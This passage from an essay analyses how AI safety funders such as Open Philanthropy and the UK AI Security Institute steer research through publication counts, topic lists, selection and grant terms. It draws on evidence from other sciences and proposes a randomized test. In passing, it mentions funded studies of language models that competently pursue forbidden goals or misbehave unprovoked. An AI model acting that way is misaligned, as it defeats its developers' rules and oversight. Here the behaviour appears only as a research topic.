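Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. They conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most when the work they want is hard to measure. On this reasoning, a salesperson paid by commission can have more freedom during office hours than an official on a fixed wage.

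A safety funder can't stop universities from counting papers, but it can fund researchers for five years instead of one, so that they need to think about the job market less often. It can also specify the research topic, so that they can't switch to another topic without giving up the grant.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A funder could pay one team to build benchmarks and judge it partly by its papers, and pay another team fixed salaries to study problems that may not lead to papers. The funder would still need a way to choose the second team and to notice if it had stopped making progress.

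Another option is to change who reviews the papers. Wentworth wanted physicists who move into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the current field, and thought dedicated venues could speed this up. Suppose a new venue raised topic B's yield in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.4 acceptances a month. A researcher would then pick topic A only if w were more than 20 times v, instead of five times. This works only if employers and funders value the new venue's papers as much as NeurIPS papers, which they are unlikely to do in the venue's first few years.

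## The view that topic lists and selection steer research more than the count does

A funder chooses which topics to invite and which applicants to fund before the funded work produces any papers. If those choices mostly determine what people study, dropping the publication count would do little to change the research.

Selection could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 people apply for 60 grants, 600 of them to work on a popular topic and 200 on a neglected one. A funder who ignores topics will fund about 45 popular projects and 15 neglected ones. A funder who accepts 15% of the neglected proposals and 5% of the others will fund 30 of each. If this second funder also rewards papers, and one in five grantees on the neglected topic switches to the popular one, as in the earlier example with topics A and B, 24 neglected projects will remain. That is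 still well above the 15 funded when topics are ignored.

The calculation depends on having 200 applicants. If only 20 people had proposed work on the neglected topic, accepting 15% of them would have produced three projects.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, with a star beside its favorites and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. It asked applicants considering several areas to avoid the ones with daggers and, ideally, to choose one with a star.

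| Group of research areas | Starred | Unmarked | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** | **3** |

The three areas marked with daggers were new designs for more transparent language models, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

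Two of these areas are surprising ones to discourage, given Open Philanthropy's stated fears. It thought many current safety techniques would probably stop working once AI became capable enough, and it was "far from confident" that any existing technique would keep working. It also saw a real possibility that no approach then under discussion would be enough for superintelligence. It did not explain the daggers, but staff may have expected most proposals in these areas to be weak, or doubted that they could identify the good ones. They didn't discourage all fundamental work, since one of the two areas under "trust from first principles" had a star.

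Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its topic list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim that these were the most important areas. Inviting proposals that staff can judge is reasonable, because evaluators who know a subject are better at telling a sound plan from a hopeless one. But it also makes familiar work easier to fund than unfamiliar work, much like the effect critics expect from publication counts. The list has this effect even if the funder doesn't count papers, so dropping a count would not fix it.

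The NSF program offers a rough comparison, since academic reviewers chose its projects and only two of the first 11 were mainly about generative AI. Open Philanthropy's own call required every project to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Neither call required papers, so publication rules can't explain the difference in subjects. Language models became much more important in the two years between the calls, but who wrote the rules and chose the projects probably explains a good deal of the difference.

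### Steering within a topic

Open Philanthropy's guide to the 21 areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists eligibility rules, optional features that would strengthen a proposal, and suggested projects. These rules could change what a researcher did even within a fashionable subject.

Many researchers were already studying how to get language models to break their developers' rules. Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, and ruled out mere mistakes, which it expected to become rarer as models became more capable. It also cared more about misbehavior nobody had tried to cause than about misbehavior a user had deliberately provoked.

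A conference might accept papers on all of these topics, and each paper would count as one publication. A grant officer who reads the proposals can tell them apart before paying for any of the work. This is good evidence that a funder can steer research more precisely through its call for proposals than through a publication count.

The guide also shows how earlier publications influenced the funder. Most of the suggested projects under the first four starred areas begin from a named paper or method. For instance, researchers could check whether a published result held up in a slightly different experiment, or extend a technique to larger models. This kind of guidance is much easier to write for a subject on which somebody has already published.

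That earlier work didn't have to pass conference review. Open Philanthropy cited informal essays and a pseudonymous social media user alongside academic papers. A researcher who wanted a neglected topic on the next list might therefore do as well with a clear forum post as with a NeurIPS paper, if the evaluators read it.

People can also follow a topic list without applying for money. A commenter on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* described using the 2025 call to help people moving into the field think about which experiments to run and which skills to learn. A count of what grantees produced would not include any effect on these people.

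### What Open Philanthropy reported afterward

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, described the results in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). According to the letter, the call helped to raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These figures cover all of its technical safety grants and measure spending, not what the projects produced. The CEO did not break down the total by research area, which would have shown how far the stars and daggers affected the awards.

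The CEO also listed the organization's biggest successes, with figures for other causes, such as more than 100,000 lives saved through global health grants and more than 3 billion farm animals helped. For AI safety, the CEO said the organization had "jumpstarted the field" and supported people and groups that went on to do important work, but gave no measure of results.

The CEO again cited evidence about people when he praised MATS in the letter. He gave the share of alumni who work in AI safety and did not mention their papers. (He disclosed that his wife had recently joined MATS as a research manager.) A public letter can't show how staff decide which grants to renew, but if the organization's leaders thought papers were its main achievement, they could easily have advertised them there.

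The CEO also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He valued funding any opportunity that looks cost-effective enough, because grantees often know more about their own work than the funder does. A detailed topic list makes the trap more likely, though Open Philanthropy said it expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas.

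### When the right people don't apply

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff reported that they had received no good applications for many important gaps. They had shifted toward working out what was missing and headhunting people to do it. This took far more staff time per dollar spent, and they closed an open call to make room for it.

Their experience shows a weakness in the view that topic lists steer research more than publication counts do. A funder can choose only among people able and willing to do the work, and universities and employers have already influenced what those people know. If a neglected topic leads to few papers and few jobs, fewer people will have trained for it by the time a funder marks it with a star, so mainstream incentives will limit the funder's choices even if the funder ignores publications.

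Headhunting can overcome part of this. A commenter on the grantmaking post thought that one grantmaker had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If this one person's impression is correct, the choice of people mattered more than anything those researchers later reported. Coefficient Giving has also begun looking for founders through *Project Tailwind*, whose web page dates from September 2026. It calls for people to launch ambitious initiatives on critical problems that "no one owns". A founder's main product may be a new organization, which a publication count would not include.

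The preferences of Coefficient Giving's staff affect a large part of the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025. The 11 funders in its main table gave about $550 million in total, so roughly 70% came from Coefficient Giving. Many of the estimates are guesses and some money is counted twice, but the compiler did not expect this to change the overall picture much. The compiler also noted that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, without waiting for applications.

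A researcher whose topic doesn't appeal to Coefficient Giving's staff therefore has far less money to compete for elsewhere. Those staff are also busy. The organization expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 and, by the digest's estimate, has 70 people working on AI safety, which works out to about $14 million in grants per person.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a grant fund run by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The government announced it in July 2025, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with more than £15 million in funding. Its backers included philanthropies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services.

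In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute asked applicants for an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also had to list up to five relevant earlier outputs. Grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The institute judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. An actionable proposal needed tangible outputs and a plan for getting the findings to people who could use them. Applicants had to pass all five criteria, as the institute explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so an excellent idea could not make up for a team that looked unable to carry it out.

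The AI Security Institute's list of topics was less restrictive than Open Philanthropy's. In *Our priority research areas*, it welcomed proposals on its two broad goals even if they didn't match any listed problem. Familiarity shaped this list too, as the institute acknowledged that it had described some subjects in more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators had worked on them. But it said at the launch that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

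#### Who got through

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. Around 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came after the expression of interest, when the institute had seen only a short description of the project, a rough budget and some evidence about the team.

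Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor from the institute for several weeks to improve the proposal. The institute said this helped applicants to "sharpen their theory of change, execution plan and budgets". Sponsors could suggest changes to a project's scope and methods, so the funder could influence the research months before a grantee had anything to publish. Sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, to prevent favoritism.

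The rules also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. Some of these funders develop advanced AI, so they could have an interest in which safety problems get attention. Nothing the institute has announced suggests that a company blocked a project. But the rule gives a company a more direct way to influence research than a count of finished papers would.

#### What grantees had to deliver

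The institute normally paid grantees monthly, after they had done the work, and only if they submitted reports on agreed milestones. At the end of the project, each grantee had to submit a final report on findings, deliverables and outcomes, along with any financial and impact assessments the institute required. Staff would then check whether the project had met all its agreed outcomes.

Acceptable deliverables included papers, code, simulations, experiments, services, prototypes, or a combination of these. A team that built a working monitoring tool could therefore complete its project without writing a paper, and a team that agreed to run a difficult experiment could presumably also finish without one, even if the result was negative.

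The schedule made it hard for the institute to judge projects by conference acceptances. It recommended that projects last four to six months, though it would consider longer ones case by case. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have finished by the end of August, before NeurIPS planned to announce its decisions on September 24.

But a six-month limit restricts the choice of questions much as a conference deadline does. Monthly milestones restrict it further, because researchers must predict what results they will have and when. These terms suit a team building a tool better than one that does not yet know how to approach its problem. The institute said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and longer-term benefits, but some theoretical work would be hard to divide into monthly steps.

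The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund has less specific reporting rules. In *Grants*, the institute offered up to £200,000 per project for research with "clear pathways to impact" that would not happen without the money. Grantees must report progress against the "financial and non-financial performance metrics" in their grant agreements, and those metrics could include papers.

#### The awards

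The 60 projects the institute announced in February 2026 spanned mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One was by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behavior and planned to apply this to controlling AI. Like many of the researchers NSF funded, economists mostly publish outside the main machine learning conferences, so a count of papers there would have undervalued Bergemann and Morris. The award supports the view that funders can change the research they get by inviting different people.

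Successful applicants came from far fewer places than the full pool of applicants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects were in eight countries. This could reflect where the strongest proposals came from, or how assessors judged teams from institutions they didn't know. Without the number of applications from each country, it is hard to say which.

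The institute also featured a project by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute had told applicants that an assessment panel would review full proposals, that a selection board would make the decisions, and that it would consider conflicts of interest. The overlap shows how small the pool of trusted experts can be, though not that anything improper happened. The size of that pool matters a great deal if selection steers the field.

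It is unclear how much the first round cost. In February, the institute described £27 million as the total funding *available* for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It now says on its website that it *awarded* over £27 million in the first round. If the later description is right, the average project received roughly £450,000.

In February, the AI Security Institute and the government both promised a second round for that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grant programs. A researcher who had prepared a proposal for the summer would have had to seek funding elsewhere. Whether a funder runs a call at all can matter more to that researcher than how the funder measures success.

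### Funders that ask for a theory of change

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, lists a clear theory of change first among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. It prefers applicants to have a concrete idea of how their work could contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI, but it will still support a promising project with a vaguer case.

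Open Philanthropy used the same criterion in its call for work on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that control how people develop and use AI). It also considered track record, strategic judgment, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. When Coefficient Giving ran the call with a January 2026 deadline, typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Counting papers at machine learning conferences would be an especially poor measure of success here, because a governance project might aim to change a law or a company's rules.

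A theory of change covers the steps that a publication count leaves out. But reviewers judge it before anyone has tested it, and those who already believe in the approach are likely to find it more convincing. How it is rated therefore depends on who the reviewers are at least as much as a paper count does.

Reviewers' tastes can affect which applications the AI Risk Mitigation Fund approves. One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

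Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and four managers score an unusual proposal +5, +1, +1 and +1. Its average is 2, so the fund rejects it. The fund accepts a conventional proposal that all four score +3. The fund says it wants to support risky projects that could do a lot of good, but averaging the scores favors projects that most managers like over those with one strong supporter.

Still, the fund's managers have backed work that would have added nothing to a count of papers. Their team, then working under the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders were skeptical at the time of explaining the subject to the public outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The managers funded him partly to find out whether the approach could work. They now consider it one of their better grants, citing the hundreds of thousands of people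 the videos have reached. That number is also easy to count, but it is closer to an outcome than the number of videos is.

### How strictly funders apply their lists

Funders differ in how they treat proposals outside their listed topics. The AI Security Institute welcomed work on unlisted problems that served its two goals. Open Philanthropy considered unlisted areas but gave priority to listed ones. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* accepts proposals only in four areas that the nonprofit considers underexplored. Even within those areas, applicants whose work differs from the specific projects the grant describes face a "significantly higher bar".

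The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also describes grants for subjects chosen in advance. The forum, an industry body, reported that 11 grantees had received more than $5 million after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content.

A strict topic list protects best against drift toward publishable topics, but it also magnifies the funder's mistakes. If Foresight's staff have overlooked an important fifth area, nobody can use this grant to point it out. A publication count, by contrast, leaves researchers free to choose a topic but rewards them for choosing one that reviewers like.

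### Track record still matters

Funders who choose people have to judge their past work, which for researchers often means looking at papers. The Alignment Project required teams to show "expertise, experience, and track record", and its form asked for a link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile. A Google Scholar profile prominently displays a researcher's total citations and h-index, so an assessor who follows a link to one will probably see both.

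Applicants could include patents, preprints and products among the five outputs on the form, which helps engineers and researchers who don't publish at conferences. But when asked what to list, the institute mentioned only publications, preferably relevant ones, and recommended including links so that assessors could check them.

The limit of five outputs reduces the reward for publishing a lot. A researcher with 80 papers can list only five of them, and splitting one good paper into three weaker ones would make the list worse. However, the outputs could come from any member of the team, so a newcomer with a senior collaborator could submit a more impressive list than an equally able newcomer without connections.

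The institute invited people who were new to alignment but was less open to people who were new to research. It would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Doctoral students could lead a project only if the university employed them. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three Stanford faculty members on two of the funded projects, including Ben Van Roy on both. Universities tend to publicize awards to their professors, so such announcements probably make the grantees look more senior than they are.

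Other funders reduce the role of papers by relying on people they trust. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy, said in *Grantmaking* that it had too little capacity to evaluate open applications, so it considered only "researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record". A researcher must therefore already be known to one of these experts. A talented outsider could find it easier to write a paper than to get a nomination.

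The AI Risk Mitigation Fund comes closest to avoiding the problem. It favors applicants who have done valuable work before, but is "very open" to people with no experience in AI safety if other signs suggest they could do well. It does not say what those signs are, and for a physicist they might well be physics papers.

None of these funders has published how much weight its reviewers give to papers, so any estimate of their importance in selection is partly a guess based on application forms. Researchers' incentive to publish is clearer. An Alignment Project grantee can satisfy the institute with a prototype and receive full payment without publishing anything, but the next funder may also ask for relevant earlier outputs, and its reviewers may find an unfamiliar prototype harder to judge than a NeurIPS paper.

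## Whether rewarding papers changes what is researched

Critics of publication counts claim that researchers change what they study when a funder rewards papers. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this claim in AI safety. Such a test would require a program to reward papers for some researchers but not for similar ones, and programs normally apply the same rules to a whole cohort.

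The evidence is better in other sciences, where governments and foundations have changed how they reward publishing. Most of that evidence concerns established scientists or whole universities, so only part of it applies to someone on a three-month fellowship or a two-year safety grant.

### Australia's payments for papers

In the 1990s, the Australian government distributed part of its university research funding by formula. From 1995 the formula included the number of works each university published, with no adjustment for the quality of articles, so a paper in *Nature* earned a university as much as one in an obscure refereed journal.

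In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Linda Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major science index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over part of that time, Australia fell from sixth to tenth in a ranking of 11 developed countries by citation impact. She concluded that the main cause of the rise in publications was probably a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding both to and within universities depended on the total number of papers.

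Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, examined which journals published the extra papers. She sorted journals into quarters by average citations and calculated Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each. The table shows how much each share changed before and after universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993.

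| Journals, by average citations | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler found no similar turning point at Australian hospitals, government agencies or the national science organization CSIRO, none of which the formula covered. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Together with the timing, these findings make the funding rules a plausible cause of the increase.

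The decline in impact is more doubtful. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Butler was wrong. They found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research. They argued that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

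Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that universities publish 25 papers in each quarter of the table, averaging 10, 5, 2 and 1 citations respectively. If the number of papers in each quarter then increases by the percentages in the last column, total citations rise by 31% while the average per paper falls by 12%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one is interested in the country's total contribution or the typical paper.

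But this doesn't fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average impact of Australian papers had risen too. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), Butler relied on relative indicators such as Australia's share of world citations. Australia's average could have risen while other countries' averages rose faster.

Butler also defended her work, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019). She pointed out that Australian academics had published more in high-impact journals too, though the growth was slower than in lower-impact ones. She rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor.

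Australia had fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before papers entered the formula, so payments for papers can't have caused that fall. They could have contributed to the later decline, since Butler found that Australia kept falling further behind the country in ninth place.

The increase in papers is therefore much better established than any loss of quality. Neither side measured whether research topics changed. Researchers can send papers to easier journals without changing what they study, so the Australian case is only indirect evidence for the critics' main claim.

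In AI safety, the effect of rewarding papers depends on which papers are counted. A funder who counts only papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR gives researchers no reason to use weaker venues. A total that includes preprints and workshop papers, as some programs' totals appear to, rewards them much as the Australian formula did. Australia had wanted to reward quality, but its formula paid for the number of papers. Spain, by contrast, paid salary bonuses from 1989 mainly for articles in roughly the top third of journals in each field. Spanish researchers also published more, and in Butler's view Spain achieved the greater productivity and more international science it wanted.

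The Australian payments went to universities, and an article's author might receive none of the money. By Butler's calculation, an article earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. The closest comparison in AI safety is a donor who judges a whole program by its papers and leaves staff to decide how to respond. Output grew while the Australian payments were still small, which suggests that such pressure can affect researchers even when nobody pays them for a paper. However, Australian academics had no particular commitment to their government's aims. Safety fellows have often chosen the field because they worry about AI, which should make them less willing to give up important work to publish more papers.

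### Cash bonuses and career rewards

Researchers may respond differently when they receive the reward themselves. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (*Changing Incentives to Publish*, 2011) studied submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of these countries introduced a new reward for publishing during the decade. The economists compared each country's submissions and published papers before and after the change, adjusting for its spending on university research and for worldwide trends.

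The next table gives their estimates. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| New reward | Countries | Submissions | Papers published | Range for papers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% | −46% to +78% |
| Money for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% | −6% to +56% |
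| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% | +11% to +63% |

Cash bonuses were associated with many more submissions but no detectable increase in published papers. Career rewards were associated with a small increase in submissions and a larger one in publications. One possible explanation is that a bonus encourages people to submit papers they already have, even if acceptance is unlikely, while the prospect of promotion encourages them to do better work over several years.

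The ranges are a reason to be cautious about that explanation. The estimate for cash bonuses is compatible with publications falling by almost half or rising by three-quarters. The estimate for career rewards depends on only two countries, and it fell to about 24% when the economists also adjusted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. In the same check, the apparent negative effect of cash bonuses on acceptance rates was no longer statistically significant.

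Franzoni and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test causality and that other reforms might have accompanied the new rewards. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) suggested that heavy pressure on scientists in some countries to publish might have led to both the bonuses and the weak submissions.

None of the safety programs described so far pays researchers a bonus for each paper. The bonuses in this study were often large, at about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and up to 50% or more in China. A safety fellow's reward for a paper is more like the German and Spanish one, since it comes mostly through later jobs and grants. In the study, only this kind of reward was clearly associated with more published papers. Universities and employers already offer it, so the result gives little indication of how much difference it would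 make if a safety funder counted papers too.

The difference between submissions and publications may not hold in machine learning either. *Science* published about 800 research articles a year throughout the decade, so researchers who submitted more papers had to compete for a fixed number of places. The main machine learning conferences have accepted more papers as submissions have grown. A safety program that encouraged its fellows to submit more often would therefore probably get more acceptances, even if the papers were no better.

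This study didn't measure topics either. Three other groups of researchers have looked more directly at what scientists choose to study.

### Long appointments and tolerance of failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded him, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong data in time. The project succeeded and won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize, but most researchers in his position would probably have taken the reviewers' advice.

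*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more forgiving funding leads scientists to take risks more often. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, usually appoints biomedical scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It lets them change projects freely, and if it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two years while they look for other funding. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and a scientist who fails has little chance of renewal.

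The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and depended mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and looked at how each group's output changed over time.

In the preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than any they had published before their appointment. Their number of papers in the bottom quarter by citations also rose, but that estimate was too imprecise to be reliable.

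The HHMI scientists' topics changed too. Librarians tag biomedical papers with standard keywords, and the HHMI scientists' papers had newer keywords than the comparison group's. Their keywords from before and after the appointment also overlapped about 10% less. This is some of the best evidence that a funder's terms can affect what scientists study, though the 10% difference is modest.

The main objection is that HHMI didn't choose people at random. Its judges may have recognized scientists who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule this out, but they noted that the two groups' papers had been similarly novel before the appointments. HHMI scientists also had generous research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so money may explain some of the effect the economists attributed to freedom.

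HHMI also considered papers. Scientists who wanted a renewal submitted their five most notable papers from the previous five years, out of an average of 29. The first review was lenient, and HHMI ended about 16% of appointments. At the second review, it paid much more attention to achievements, especially highly cited papers, and ended about 28% of the remaining appointments. The study therefore compares two ways of judging scientists by their work. It suggests that reviewing a few of their best papers after a long time leaves more room for risky topics than frequent reviews do.

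HHMI scientists published at about the same rate as the other group for three years after the appointments and moved ahead only after four or five. A safety funder that became more tolerant of failure but kept its grants at two years would probably see no benefit before they ended.

Tolerance matters even less in a three-month fellowship, because fellows have to impress the next employer almost immediately. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, found a similar limit when they asked a nationally representative sample of academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants. They varied the length and size of the grants at random, so differences in the answers can't be due to who received which offer. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed.

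These answers show what academics thought they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Still, few safety fellows have anything like tenure, so a longer grant might stop them from rushing to meet conference deadlines without leading them to choose riskier topics.

HHMI's aims were also very broad. A scientist who switched from one disease to another was still doing what the institute wanted, but a safety researcher with the same freedom could drift into making AI systems more capable. A safety funder can therefore offer HHMI's terms only to people it trusts to care about the same risks.

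### The cost of changing topics

Critics assume that researchers will move to a more publishable topic if the reward is large enough. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how large the reward has to be for biomedical scientists, using NIH calls for proposals on particular subjects. It found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money.

He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to each call. Similarity influenced whether a scientist applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

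In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation of similarity took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). This is a small shift, and *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) compares a similar one to switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another while using the same laboratory animal. Dinerstein also reports the draft's extra $1 million but describes the award as only about 65% larger, so the dollar figure is best read as a rough estimate.

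The targeted calls may still have been worth the extra cost, because Myers found in the published version that more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants.

He studied payments for working on a topic, not rewards for papers, but what a researcher loses by switching topics matters in both cases. In the earlier worked example, a funder's reward raised the value of a month on topic A to 4v, compared with 3.6v on topic B, and the researcher switched at once. Suppose instead that the researcher would lose three months of work while learning the new subject. That loss of 10.8v would take 27 months to recover at a gain of 0.4v a month, so a researcher who planned only to the end of a two-year grant would stay with topic B.

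The difficulty of switching topics therefore protects established researchers from the effect that critics fear, but it protects newcomers much less because they have little to give up. A fellow who arrives without a topic can easily choose the more publishable one, and may then find it hard to leave. If rewarding papers changes anyone's topic, it is most likely to be someone at this stage.

The $1 million figure does not apply to AI safety. Biomedical scientists may have to replace equipment and animals when they change topics, while many safety researchers need only different software and computing time. People who already worry about AI risk should also need less persuading to work on it. Programs can influence a newcomer's first topic cheaply, since an additional MATS fellow costs a small fraction of $1 million.

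Making a change last may be harder. In Dinerstein's account of the draft, many scientists returned to their main interests when the targeted grant ended. An established machine learning researcher whom a safety funder attracts for two years could do the same.

Calls for grant proposals may influence what scientists research more than the grants themselves do. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, examined calls on specific subjects from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They compared how the research topics of grant winners, unsuccessful applicants, and similar scientists who had not applied changed over time. Applicants moved toward the subject of the call more than nonapplicants did, but winners moved no faster than unsuccessful applicants.

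There are at least two explanations. Applicants may have had to read new literature, find collaborators and plan experiments to apply, and then continued some of that work without the grant. Or they may have applied because they were already moving toward the subject. Mancuso and Broström said they had not definitively separated these explanations.

The first explanation would be good news for safety funders that attract many applicants. Some of the applicants whom the Alignment Project turned down may have continued with alignment anyway. That seems less likely for those who wrote only a short expression of interest, because a full proposal takes much more preparation, and people who have prepared more lose more by leaving alignment.

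Rewarding papers could also affect people who never receive the reward. An applicant who chooses a publishable project to impress a funder may keep working on it after a rejection.

### A test for safety programs

A group of safety programs could measure how counting publications affects what researchers study by randomly varying what they ask researchers to report. Mentorship programs are a good place to start because their participants often haven't settled on a topic.

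The programs would admit fellows as usual. Before starting, each fellow and mentor would describe two projects that they would be willing to do. A panel of outside experts would then rate every project for its value to safety and for its chance of acceptance at a main conference. Only after that would the programs divide the fellows into two groups at random:

- **Papers:** staff tell fellows that decisions about extension funding will depend partly on their progress toward a main-conference paper.
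- **Findings:** staff tell fellows that the decisions will depend on a two-page account of what they learned, including what failed, and who could use it. The people making the decisions do not see any publications.

The main result would be how often fellows in each group chose the more publishable of their two projects, and how the panel had rated the projects they chose and rejected. Both groups would still face the same job market, so any difference between them would be due to the program's own rule. The staff would have to follow the rules they had announced, because later cohorts would soon hear if they didn't.

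Fellows who share a mentor would discuss their rules with each other, so the programs should put them in the same group. Fellows in different groups could still talk, and those who heard about the other rule might respond less to their own. The test could then understate the effect of counting publications.

Six months later, the panel would check what the fellows had worked on, without knowing which group they belonged to. Publications alone would not be enough for this. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* describes a large project that automatically sorts scientists' papers into topics and compares those from before and after a grant. The project has data on more than 90,000 grants, far more than any panel could read. But RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, which takes a similar approach, acknowledges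 that it analyzed only publications. In a test of rewards for papers, that method would miss fellows who chose questions that didn't lead to a paper, so the panel would also need to read project plans, code and unpublished notes.

Suppose half of the findings group would choose the more publishable project, and rewarding papers would raise this to 60%, as in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 385 fellows in each group, and somewhat more because of the grouping by mentor. One MATS cohort of 120 could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. But several programs could run the test together in a year or two, since 770 fellows is about a third of the number Żurek expected to finish research programs in 2026.

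Some funders already accept much more randomness than this. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among those that have chosen grants by lottery from proposals above a minimum standard. Such a lottery can fund a weaker proposal while rejecting a clearly better one, according to the paper. Varying the reporting rules avoids this problem because every fellow has already won a place on merit.

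A funder could run the same test with two-year grants, but it would have to announce the rules before applicants wrote their full proposals, because the topic is largely fixed by the time a grant begins. The funder could assign the rules to applicants who had passed a first round, then compare the projects in their full proposals with those they had first suggested. Reviewers would need to score both groups' proposals by the same criteria, since different criteria might lead them to select different topics.

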